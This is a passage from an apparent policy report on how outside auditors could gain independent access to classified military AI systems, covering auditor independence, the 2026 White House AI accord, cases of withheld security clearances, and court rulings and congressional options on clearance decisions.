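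Auditing a textile plant is also very different from auditing a classified AI system. Gujarat's auditors sold a cheap, routine service, and some of them evidently made up readings. A university laboratory has a scientific reputation to lose and would be much less likely to invent an error rate, so we shouldn't expect 29% of its results to be false. If dependence on the agency affects the laboratory's work, it is more likely to affect what the laboratory tests and how it words the report.

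In other ways, agencies have more control than the plants had. The plants were legally required to submit audits, whereas an agency can usually decide not to have an outside one. Even so, around 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them, and the reform did not clearly change this. Gujarat's engineers could also check a reading by visiting with the right equipment. To check an error rate on classified footage, a second team would need clearances and access to the same footage, which would mean repeating the approval steps.

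The effect of repeat business extends beyond Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### What AI auditors mean by independence

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) drew lessons for AI from audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make the developers and users of algorithms accountable, and that much would depend on how the audit system let outsiders take part.

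Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of several organisations that test AI models, give a more detailed account of what independence requires. They write about auditing AI companies, but most of their conditions would make sense for an agency too. They say auditors should be free from commercial and political influence and disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people who move between industry and auditing should observe a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

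An auditor could meet the financial conditions and still rely on the audited agency for access. For example, a nonprofit that takes no money from a military service has no payment to disclose, but it may lose its facility clearance if the service does not renew their agreement. Disclosure rules for classified work would need to cover who sponsors the auditor's clearance as well as who pays for the audit.

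A strict cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who already hold clearances and understand military AI, because they got both the clearance and the experience by working for an agency or its contractors. The auditor would then have to find sponsors for newcomers, which would probably make it more dependent on the agency, at least for a while.

The proposals and current practice differ most in the auditor's contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge, instead of just confirming results on tests the company has selected. They would let the company correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. The Government Accountability Office similarly sends drafts to the Pentagon for comment. An agency that reviews a contractor's report before publication has more power, because the contractor cannot publish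 without the agency's approval.

The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The auditor could give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public sees a summary or a redacted version. These arrangements are familiar in classified work, and the paper does not treat secrecy itself as a threat to independence. But secrecy makes it more important that the auditor can choose what to examine, since few readers will be able to check the findings.

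Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. They equate the lowest with the best of current practice in AI, and say that the top two are not yet feasible. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception. An audit in which the agency selects the images, the logs and the model version would rank low on this scale however good the testers were, because they would be taking most of the important facts on trust.

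### The White House accord

The government recently endorsed outside audits of AI companies but left the companies to choose the auditors. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

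Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

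The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. Their independent board committees will aim to meet by the end of January to review compliance. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their job has also become a little vaguer. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, whereas the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has them "monitor model safety".

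Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope, and meet its commitment with a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism of the text is accurate. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another audit firm, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Gujarat had such undercutting, with audits selling for less than the cost of the measurements.

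Some companies had arranged their own outside testing. In October, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations of its models would create meaningful oversight. The same doubt applies to any audited body that sets the terms of access, including an agency.

A company that chooses a lenient auditor takes risks that an agency does not. Business customers can ask who did the audit and what it left out, and outside researchers can often test the product themselves, but nobody outside the government can test a classified targeting system. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the December deadlines, but the accord puts no matching duty on the intelligence agencies he oversees, or on the military, to hire outside auditors for the AI they run.

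### Would an agency want a strict auditor?

Defence officials can reasonably reply that their incentives differ from those in the Gujarat evidence. A plant owner gains from a false pollution report because other people drink the water, whereas a military service has to fight with the weapons it buys, so it has strong reason to find the faults first. The service also knows more than an outside body would about which testers understand the system and can keep its secrets. And organisations do sometimes invite critics in, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

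An agency's interest in an accurate audit depends on who would be harmed by the software's errors. If the software overlooks a missile launcher, the service's own troops may be harmed, so the service will want to know. If it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the lorry driver is the person most likely to die. An intelligence agency may likewise have little to lose when its software wrongly flags someone who never finds out. The agency still has legal duties and a reputation to protect in these cases, but its position is closer to the plant owner's. The case for letting it choose the auditor is therefore stronger for tests of combat performance than for tests of lawfulness or harm to civilians.

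Which officials choose the auditor also matters. The troops who depend on a system may find its faults years later, after the manager who was under pressure to deliver it has moved on. Congress evidently did not think the services' interest in good weapons was enough when it created the Pentagon test office.

Even an agency that wants accurate findings may want to keep them private. It could hire the toughest testers available, fix everything they found and then refuse to let them publish. The system would improve, but the public would have to take the agency's word for that.

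## Have clearances been withheld or revoked to block scrutiny?

In May 2006 a Justice Department office closed an inquiry into the department's lawyers because President George W. Bush would not let its investigators see the surveillance programme the lawyers had approved. The refusal stopped the investigators for 18 months, even though members of Congress had requested the inquiry. As government employees, the investigators had an easier route to classified information than an outside auditor would.

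### The inquiry into the surveillance lawyers

The Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) investigates misconduct by Justice Department lawyers and reports to the Attorney General. Its 2006 case concerned a programme that Bush had authorised after the September 11 attacks. The NSA was intercepting some international calls and messages without a court order when it had reason to believe one party was linked to al-Qaeda. Justice Department lawyers had advised that this was legal. After *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, Democratic congressman Maurice Hinchey and three colleagues asked OPR to investigate the lawyers' role.

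H. Marshall Jarrett, who ran OPR, opened an inquiry by early February and sought clearances for himself and six of his staff. *Gonzales*, a CBS News story by Hendin and Lambidakis based on his memos, reports that for the next three months he wrote to his superiors that he was "unable to move forward". One superior said he did not know when anyone would consider the request. Meanwhile, a large team from the department's Criminal Division had quickly received clearances to find out who had leaked the programme to the newspaper. Some lawyers in the Civil Division, which would handle lawsuits over the programme, also had clearances, as did the five private individuals on a federal privacy board.

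On May 9 officials told OPR that it would not get the clearances. The next day Jarrett wrote to Hinchey that "without these clearances, we cannot investigate this matter". Dissenting members quoted the letter in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 109-528* (2006). Six weeks after Jarrett wrote it, they still could not tell whether NSA or the Justice Department had made the decision.

Arlen Specter, the Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Attorney General Alberto Gonzales as soon as the inquiry closed, pointing out that OPR reported to Gonzales, who could therefore supervise any sensitive work it did (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2006). At a hearing in July, Specter asked him why so many other lawyers had clearances when OPR did not. Gonzales answered that the President decided who had access for non-operational purposes (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Department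 of Justice Oversight*, 2007).

Gonzales said Bush blocked the probe because he had decided that security required a "strict limit" on how many people learned of the programme for non-operational purposes, according to the Reporters Committee's *President Blocked Probe of NSA Surveillance Program, Gonzales Says* (2006). The White House spokesman, Tony Snow, added that the programme already had a legal review every 45 days, in which the Attorney General took part, and that OPR was the wrong office to investigate it.

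The House Judiciary Committee majority argued similarly when it opposed a resolution demanding the government's documents. It said that OPR judges lawyers' conduct and has no role in deciding whether a Defense Department programme is legal, and that NSA's inspector general was already reviewing the programme. Jarrett had given the first argument some support. His February letter, quoted in part in Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* (2006), took up Hinchey's request without setting aside the question of whether the surveillance was lawful.

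These are reasons to narrow the inquiry, though, and Gonzales could have told OPR to examine only the lawyers' conduct. NSA's inspector general was not responsible for Justice Department lawyers. The secrecy argument is also weak, because Jarrett wanted to add seven people and the government had already given access to leak investigators and members of a privacy board, none of whom helped to run the programme.

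Whether Bush meant to protect anyone is less clear. HuffPost recounted a *National Journal* report that Gonzales kept advising Bush about the inquiry after learning that his conduct would be central to it. The inquiry closed shortly after Jarrett said he wanted to interview two senior lawyers who had clashed with Gonzales over the programme. Gonzales had the most obvious conflict of interest, but *Justice reopens surveillance inquiry*, by Eggen, reports that he recommended granting the clearances and that Bush overruled him.

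Michael Mukasey replaced Gonzales in November 2007, and within days OPR had its clearances and Jarrett reopened the inquiry. The Justice Department's inspector general had by then been examining the department's part in the programme for about a year, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in *White House Allows Clearances In NSA Investigation* (2007), so another office had taken up some of the scrutiny while OPR waited. OPR still had not finished its inquiry in July 2009.

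That month, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, blamed the limits on access for the Justice Department's failure to review the programme properly in its first phase. Until early 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer who knew about the programme in the department's office that advises the President on legality. His own supervisor learned of his work on it from the press. When other lawyers gained access in 2003, they found what they considered serious factual and legal flaws in Yoo's opinions, and the resulting dispute with the White House nearly led several senior officials to resign in March 2004. The limits reduced the number of people who could leak the secret, but for about two years they also hid the mistakes from anyone in a position to correct them.

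OPR's staff probably had security clearances in the usual sense, since Jarrett wrote that the office had used information classified at the highest levels in earlier investigations. They needed admission to this particular programme, which everyone in the affair referred to as "clearances", and the White House controlled the list of people admitted. An independent sponsor would not have helped them unless it also had some power over that list.

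### JASON and its sponsors

The Pentagon has twice stopped supporting JASON, a group of academics who do classified work, without revoking anyone's clearance. JASON advises the government on technical problems. Agencies commission its studies, and most of the results are classified or otherwise restricted. In 2019 it had about 60 members, who held top-secret clearances and spent each summer working together in La Jolla, California, according to a Reuters article by Levinson (2019). JASON does not audit agencies, since they choose the questions, but it picks its own members, which is one kind of independence an auditor would want.

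In late 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for much of JASON's work for 42 years, insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members refused because they decided the three did not meet their standards. DARPA then cancelled JASON's contract, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor After DARPA Cancels Contract*.

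DARPA's spokesperson said JASON had stayed too focused on physics when the agency needed help with information technology. Members replied that nearly 40% of them had doctorates in other fields, according to a press report reposted by Information Security News. DARPA may have had a point, since by that count most members were still physicists, and an agency is entitled to buy the expertise it needs. But it could have asked JASON to recruit computer scientists, and instead it asked for three particular people.

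The short interruption ended in May 2002, when JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with another Pentagon office, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (*JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract*, Physics Today, 2002). The nonprofit MITRE managed this contract, as it had the previous one.

The second dispute began in March 2019. By then the contract had become more important to the rest of the government, because the Pentagon paid MITRE to run JASON and any other agency could commission a study by placing an order under that contract. The Pentagon had asked for bids on a new five-year version. Days before the old one expired, it cancelled the competition and offered to pay for a single study instead, according to Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. Other agencies would have lost their usual way to order studies. The National Nuclear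 Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had JASON studies under way at the time.

Michael Griffin, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, made the decision. His office refused to discuss it, which left JASON's supporters with no stated reason to rebut. An official familiar with the contract told Aftergood that he did not know the reason. Griffin may have thought that the Pentagon was paying the overhead for work that other agencies wanted, or that he could get similar advice elsewhere. There is no evidence that he was trying to suppress a particular study.

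NNSA stepped in to keep JASON going for a year. In May 2019, members of both parties in the House and Senate wrote that losing JASON could harm national security, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which follows government secrecy. Congress then directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group and expected the Pentagon's acquisition office to take over managing it. But the Pentagon requested no money for JASON for fiscal year 2021. The House added $3 million for overhead, FAS reported at the end of 2020.

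In 2021 MITRE received a new umbrella contract worth up to $47 million, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. The latest order under it provides up to $7 million for support to JASON from March 2026 to February 2027. HigherGov (2026) lists the awarding office as Research and Engineering, which Griffin had headed when he tried to drop the group. The umbrella contract was due to expire on August 27, 2026, and the Pentagon advertised for a federally funded or university-affiliated research centre to manage JASON afterwards, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The notice listed JASON's membership as about 70.

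JASON has survived both attempts, but it had advantages that a new group of AI auditors would lack: decades of work, customers in several agencies and supporters in both parties. It depended on those customers and supporters each time because, unlike the State Department's historical committee, it had no statute of its own in 2002 or early 2019. A small auditor with one contract could lose its work and its facility clearance before anyone in Congress had heard of it.

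Having several customers would give an auditor some protection only if each customer could act separately. NNSA wanted JASON's advice in 2019 but ordered it through a Pentagon contract, so it had to find a new arrangement when the Pentagon withdrew. The same could happen to an independent sponsor that relied on the Pentagon to administer its auditors' contracts.

### When colleagues lose their clearances too

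On April 9, 2025, President Trump signed memoranda against Chris Krebs and Miles Taylor, two former officials who had contradicted or criticised him. Krebs had run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, until Trump fired him in 2020 for refusing to support the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election. Taylor, a former Department of Homeland Security official, had written under the name "Anonymous" about resistance to Trump inside the government.

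Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance that Krebs held. According to the Benton Institute's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, he also told them to suspend, pending a review, clearances held by people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. In the memorandum on Taylor, Trump ordered the same suspension for people at the University of Pennsylvania.

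Trump decided both cases himself, citing the two men's past conduct. The White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* links Krebs to a wider complaint that officials suppressed conservative speech. The White House's *Addressing Risks Associated with an Egregious Leaker and Disseminator of Falsehoods* (2025) alleges that Taylor illegally published classified conversations to sell a book. Officials can properly revoke a clearance for leaking secrets, so the reason given for Taylor would be ordinary if the allegation were true. But the allegation would not explain why his association with a university made other people there a security risk.

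Neither memorandum stopped an audit. Krebs and Taylor were no longer in government, and their colleagues were not investigating the White House. The immediate damage to SentinelOne was also small. The company said fewer than ten employees held clearances and it expected no material effect on its business, according to CRN's *Trump Revokes Security Clearance For Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*.

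The memoranda may have had more effect on people they did not name. Two days after Trump signed them, Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) reported that the industry had mostly declined to comment. Many security companies sell to the government, and they had just learned that hiring the wrong person could affect the clearances of everyone else on staff. But companies also avoid political arguments for other reasons, and the article covers only the first two days.

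A university thinking of hosting AI auditors would have to consider the same risk. Suppose it has 60 cleared researchers, most of them working on radar and nuclear physics, and a professor wants to add a team of five to test military AI. The team then publishes a critical summary, or a member gives an angry interview. If the President responded as he did to Krebs, all 65 people could lose access while officials reviewed them, and the radar work would stop even though nobody on it was involved in the audit.

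A suspension that reached everyone at the university would include its senior manager and security officer, which would put its facility clearance in doubt as well.

Such an order may be very unlikely in any given year, but the university's lawyers would still weigh that risk against the benefits of hosting five auditors, which might be one modest grant and a few papers that the agency must approve. They could reasonably advise against hosting them even if they put the chance of an order at 1%. They might also approve the team on condition that it avoids publicity, or choose a professor known to get on well with the Pentagon, which would give the agency a less critical auditor without its having asked for one.

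Setting up a separate legal entity to hold the clearance would help a university less than it might expect, because the 2025 memoranda applied to organisations "associated with" the person named, and a university would have trouble denying an association with an institute it had founded. Some people who lost their clearances have gone to court, but a university deciding whether to host a team cannot count on winning such a case, or on winning it quickly.

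The universities that would risk the most by hosting auditors are also the most convenient hosts, because they already have facility clearances, secure rooms and staff who know the rules. A small college with no classified work would risk almost nothing, but it would first have to find a sponsor and go through the clearance process.

### Refusals that leave no record

There is no well-known case of an agency refusing a clearance to an outside AI auditor. This is weak evidence that agencies have never turned one away, because most refusals would happen before any official had to record a decision.

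An auditor usually starts by asking a programme office whether it is interested in a test. The office can say that it has no requirement for one, or just not reply. Either way, no request reaches DCSA, whose rejection figures cover only requests that sponsors made. The auditor's staff also wouldn't appear in figures on people whom officials found ineligible, because nobody investigated them.

The OPR case became public because Hinchey had asked for an inquiry and Jarrett had to tell him why there wouldn't be one. Jarrett had also put his requests in memos, and a Senate committee could question the Attorney General under oath. It still took more than two months to establish who had made the decision. A nonprofit whose e-mail went unanswered would have much less evidence to show a senator.

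An auditor who knew which office to ask about might obtain some internal messages through a Freedom of Information Act request. But agencies can withhold records of their deliberations, and they sometimes interpret that exemption broadly. Aftergood noted in 2019 that the Department of Agriculture had used it to withhold an unclassified JASON report on estimating crop production. Messages about whether to sponsor a particular laboratory seem to fit the exemption more easily than that report did.

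Auditors who are refused sponsorship have their own reasons to keep quiet. A laboratory that complains publicly about one programme office may find the next one less willing to talk, and the first office may really have had no money or no staff free to supervise visitors. Other laboratories will never have asked, because they had heard how hard it is to find a sponsor.

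## Can Congress or the courts take the decision away from the agency?

A laboratory that no agency will sponsor could ask a court to intervene. The government would cite Department of the Navy v. Egan, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling about a labourer at a submarine base, which its lawyers still rely on when people sue over clearances. Judges have since avoided applying parts of that ruling, but mostly in cases involving people who already held clearances. Congress has more power to intervene than the courts do, though how much more is unsettled.

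### The labourer at the Trident base

In November 1981 Thomas Egan started work at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that repaired nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because he had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, had left two earlier gun convictions off his application, and had admitted to past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he hadn't read the form as asking about convictions more than seven years old, and that he had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. The Navy stood by its decision and dismissed him, because it treated every job at the facility as sensitive and had no other work there to offer him.

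Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The Board decided that it could not review whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance. An appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court sided with the Navy by five votes to three. Writing for the majority in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Blackmun (1988) held that the Board could check whether the Navy had really denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether a transfer was feasible and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures, but could not review the substance of the denial.

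Blackmun's constitutional reason was that the President is commander in chief, so his authority to control access to national security information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". His practical reason was that an official deciding on a clearance has to predict whether someone might give away secrets, perhaps under pressure, and an outside body without expertise could not sensibly decide how much risk of error was acceptable. The official can refuse for reasons unrelated to the person's conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. Blackmun added that nobody has a "right" to a clearance.

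The last part of the opinion is about the civil service statute. Under that statute, the Board upholds a dismissal if most of the evidence supports it. But officials may grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so they must refuse in doubtful cases. If the Navy had to prove its case to the Board, employees would tend to win those cases, and Blackmun found no sign that Congress had wanted that.

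### How far the ruling reaches

The fullest recent argument for executive control is in Katsas (2024), the decision in *Lee v. Garland* by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The FBI had revoked the clearance of Jason Lee, an intelligence officer, after he failed three polygraph tests, and then dismissed him. Lee said the examiners had discriminated against him because of his Chinese ancestry, and that one had retaliated against him for telling journalists about the FBI's polygraph methods. The court refused to consider these claims, even though they rested on the Constitution.

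Katsas argued that the Constitution gives the decision to the executive branch, and that presidents since George Washington have kept secrets to protect defence and diplomacy. He also argued that judges have no workable standard for reviewing it. For example, the examiners had asked Lee about his exposure to Chinese dialects. To decide whether this was prejudice or sensible caution, a judge would have to decide what matters in a clearance investigation, and the Egan ruling reserved that judgment for security officials.

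This reasoning is persuasive when an agency is deciding whether to trust a particular auditor. A security agency may know that a foreign intelligence service has been trying to recruit one of the laboratory's engineers, and may be unable to say so in court without exposing its source. If a judge granted the engineer access and the error rates then leaked, the military service would have to deal with the consequences. But the argument is much weaker when a programme office declines to sponsor a laboratory, because nobody has predicted anything about the laboratory's staff.

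On a narrower reading, Egan's case decided only what one statute allowed the Board to do. Blackmun called the question "narrow" and wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress has a say. The three dissenting justices also treated the case as a question about the statute, though they read it in Egan's favour. They pointed out that the Navy could have avoided the Board by using a different section of the law, which would have given Egan a hearing inside the agency.

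The D.C. Circuit left this reading open. Katsas barred constitutional claims only where Congress has not restricted the President, and noted that Congress had not tried to restrict clearance decisions or make them reviewable. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, an essay in a *Stanford Law Review* symposium, argues that the decision nonetheless closed a safety valve that the Supreme Court had left for constitutional claims. That seems right for someone like Lee, who has to sue under current law. A future statute could still change the answer, although the President would quote the passage about authority that exists apart from Congress.

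### Orders that skip the usual process

President Trump's 2025 orders raised a different question, because he took away clearances without anyone assessing the people who held them. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than two decades. One of his clients filed the complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine that led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump put Zaid on a list of people whose access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest" and told agencies to revoke any clearances they held.

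In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the order as it applied to Zaid. He accepted that courts cannot review an official's judgment about one person, but a 1993 appeals decision that Katsas had left in place allows them to review the methods officials use. In the 1993 case, government employees objected to questions about drug use and mental health on clearance forms, and the judges heard their constitutional claims but rejected them.

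Ali found that no agency had assessed Zaid and that Trump's memorandum did not mention national security. He concluded that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government. He therefore found that Zaid was likely to show that the revocation violated his freedom of speech, his right to a fair process and his clients' right to choose their lawyer. Ali also quoted the government's brief from Egan's case, in which the government had agreed that the Board could find a denial invalid if an agency had skipped required procedures.

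Four of his colleagues had already ruled against orders that suspended clearances across entire law firms. The orders also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired them. Ali's opinion quotes what each judge wrote about clearances:

- In Perkins Coie's case, Beryl Howell held that courts could review a discriminatory policy that the President had applied to a group. The government had not even claimed that national security was the motive.
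- John Bates agreed with the government that the merits of any individual clearance decision were beyond review, but heard Jenner & Block's constitutional claims about the revocation process.
- Richard Leon likewise reviewed the lack of process in the suspensions at WilmerHale. He declined to give "unlimited deference to the broad concept of national interest".
- Loren AliKhan, ruling for Susman Godfrey, held that Katsas's decision did not protect a blanket revocation "divorced from national security concerns".

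The government appealed all five rulings. On March 2, 2026, it told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop the law-firm appeals, but it then changed its mind and the court let it continue (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). The Justice Department (2026) filed its opening brief on March 6. President Obama had appointed two of the three judges on the panel, and the third had worked in the first Trump administration (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Ex-Trump Official, Obama Picks to Decide Big Law Orders Case*). At the hearing on May 14, the government's lawyer said courts could not review a revocation even if the President's reason was the person's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The panel does not appear to have ruled by early December.

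Zaid has his clearance back for now, Law & Crime reported. More cases are likely. In August, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he would sue to get his own clearance back, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his* (2026).

If the five rulings survive, they will partly protect the university in the earlier example, which feared losing 65 clearances over one critical audit. A blanket suspension of everyone on campus would look much like the law-firm orders. But relief can be slow. Trump signed the memorandum on Zaid in March 2025, and the injunction was not due to take effect until January 13, 2026. A radar group that lost its access for ten months might lose its contract and some of its staff.

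An administration could also avoid the problem by following the procedures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia left agencies free to revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons through the ordinary process. If an agency had first investigated him, written down a security concern and let him reply, he would have had trouble arguing that the concern was a pretext, because the D.C. Circuit refused to examine motive in Lee's case. Courts are therefore less able to stop a retaliatory revocation when an official hides the motive than when a President announces it.

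An auditor that never had a clearance has a weaker case than Zaid, who could show that the government took away his clearance, publicly called him untrustworthy and damaged his career. A laboratory that has never found a sponsor can show only that an office didn't give it a contract. If an agency ended an existing audit contract because it disliked the auditor's public criticism, the auditor might have a free-speech claim. The Supreme Court allowed such claims by government contractors in 1996, in a case about a rubbish haulier in Kansas, but it did not decide whether people still seeking a contract could bring them.

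### When judges decided need-to-know

Courts have sometimes gone further and decided who needed to see particular secrets. The best examples come from the American prison at Guantánamo Bay, where the government held men it suspected of terrorism. A 2005 statute let the detainees ask the D.C. Circuit to review military tribunals' findings that they were enemy combatants. Their lawyers could get clearances, but the two sides disagreed about how much of the classified evidence the lawyers needed to see.

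In July 2007, the court in Bismullah v. Gates presumed that a detainee's cleared lawyer had a need to know all the government's information about the client, including material the tribunal had never seen. This presumption reversed the usual burden of persuasion. The government could withhold some highly sensitive items from the lawyer, but had to show them to the judges.

The presumption lasted less than a year. In June 2008 the Supreme Court held in Boumediene v. Bush that the detainees could use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging imprisonment before a judge. It then set aside the Bismullah decision and sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit, which dismissed it in January 2009 after concluding that it no longer had jurisdiction over reviews under the 2005 statute.

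Two months later, in Al Odah v. United States, the same court set the test for habeas cases. A judge had ordered the government to give cleared lawyers unredacted copies of classified documents. The appeals court held that a judge must first find the information relevant and material, meaning at least helpful to the detainee's case. The judge must then find that the lawyer's access is necessary for a proper review of the detention, and that no alternative, such as a summary, would be an effective substitute. This test is harder to meet than the Bismullah presumption, but a judge still applies it.

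That test would not help an AI auditor in court, even though error rates by weather are relevant to whether a targeting system works and an average would be a poor substitute. The judges in the Guantánamo cases could order access only because they had a detention to review and could not do it fairly if one side's lawyers were unable to read the evidence. An auditor has no such case. Federal courts require plaintiffs to have suffered a legal injury of their own, and wanting to know a classifier's accuracy, even for good public reasons, is not an injury. Anyone can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the requester doesn't get them if the judge agrees that they are properly classified.

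An auditor could sometimes gain access to a classified AI system through someone else's court case. If prosecutors relied on such a system to identify a suspect, the defence might ask the judge to let a cleared expert examine it. The expert would work under a protective order and see only what the defence needed. Many of the people whom military AI misidentifies will never appear in an American court, so their cases would not give an auditor this access.

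### What Congress could require

Unlike a court, Congress can act without an injured plaintiff. It could require the Defense Department by law to give auditors access to the models, test data and logs they ask for, and the law could name the body that chooses those auditors. Congress already directs the President to issue clearance procedures, and it has given particular boards access by law.

Such a law would be easiest to defend if it let security officials keep deciding whom to trust and changed only who decides what an audit requires. Deciding whether a tester needs last month's mission logs does not require predicting the tester's loyalty, so the practical half of Blackmun's reasoning hardly applies. The constitutional half is more of a problem because Blackmun also wrote that the agency responsible for secrets must have broad discretion over who may have access to them. A President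 could argue that this discretion also covers need-to-know.

Congress would cite its own constitutional powers, including those Katsas listed in Lee's case, such as raising armies, maintaining a navy and making rules for the armed forces. In 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Under Jackson's approach, a President who defied an access statute would have to show that the Constitution gives him control of classified information and gives Congress no power to limit that control, which is a question the Supreme Court has never decided.

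In 1998 the Justice Department told Congress that a bill allowing intelligence employees to take classified complaints directly to congressional committees was unconstitutional. Congress passed a milder version, which sends the complaints through inspectors general first. The White House would probably raise the same objection to a law giving auditors access, then bargain with Congress over exceptions.

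Congress could also make an access law easier to enforce by requiring the agency to give written reasons for any refusal by a fixed date and letting the auditor sue if none arrived. A judge can check whether the agency gave reasons without deciding whether it was right about the risk, much as the Board could check the Navy's procedures in Egan's case. If Congress also wanted judges to review the reasons, it would have to say so clearly, and the constitutional objection would be stronger.

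Congress could also refuse to fund a targeting system's deployment until an outside auditor had tested it. The President could still keep the system secret, but the service could not field it. Congress imposed a funding condition on secrecy rules for fiscal year 1988, barring agencies from spending money to enforce certain secrecy agreements that federal employees had to sign. A federal judge in Washington struck the condition down, relying partly on the Egan ruling. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 1989 because the judge had reached the constitutional question too hastily, and it left the question open.

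Refusing to fund a deployment is a more traditional use of Congress's spending power than telling agencies how to handle secrets, so it would probably be easier to defend. Politics may be the harder problem, because few members of Congress want to explain why troops are waiting for a weapon, and Congress often lets the Secretary of Defense waive such conditions on national security grounds. An agency that expects a waiver has little reason to give the auditors access.

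The third possibility is to put the auditors in the legislative branch, for example by giving GAO the money to hire machine-learning specialists. GAO already clears its own staff, and no agency can end its mandate by declining to renew a contract. GAO would still have to get the data, and although it can sue an agency that withholds records, it can't sue over activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which would include some uses of the most sensitive AI.

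Legislative auditors also can't give orders. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive tasks to an official it can remove, in that case the head of GAO. A legislative auditor could therefore report that a system mistakes too many lorries for missile launchers, but could not make the service stop using it. This limit matters little for most audits, because few people have proposed giving outside auditors that power.

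### A sponsor the President can dismiss

Congress could instead put an independent sponsor in the executive branch. It would once have protected the sponsor's members by allowing the President to remove them only for misconduct or neglect. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that such protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had shielded the commission's members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be free to dismiss those who use it on his behalf.

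The Court held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", as the commission does by making rules and suing companies, but it did not fully define that power. It also did not settle the position of lower-ranking officials who answer to a department head. On the same day, it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's history.

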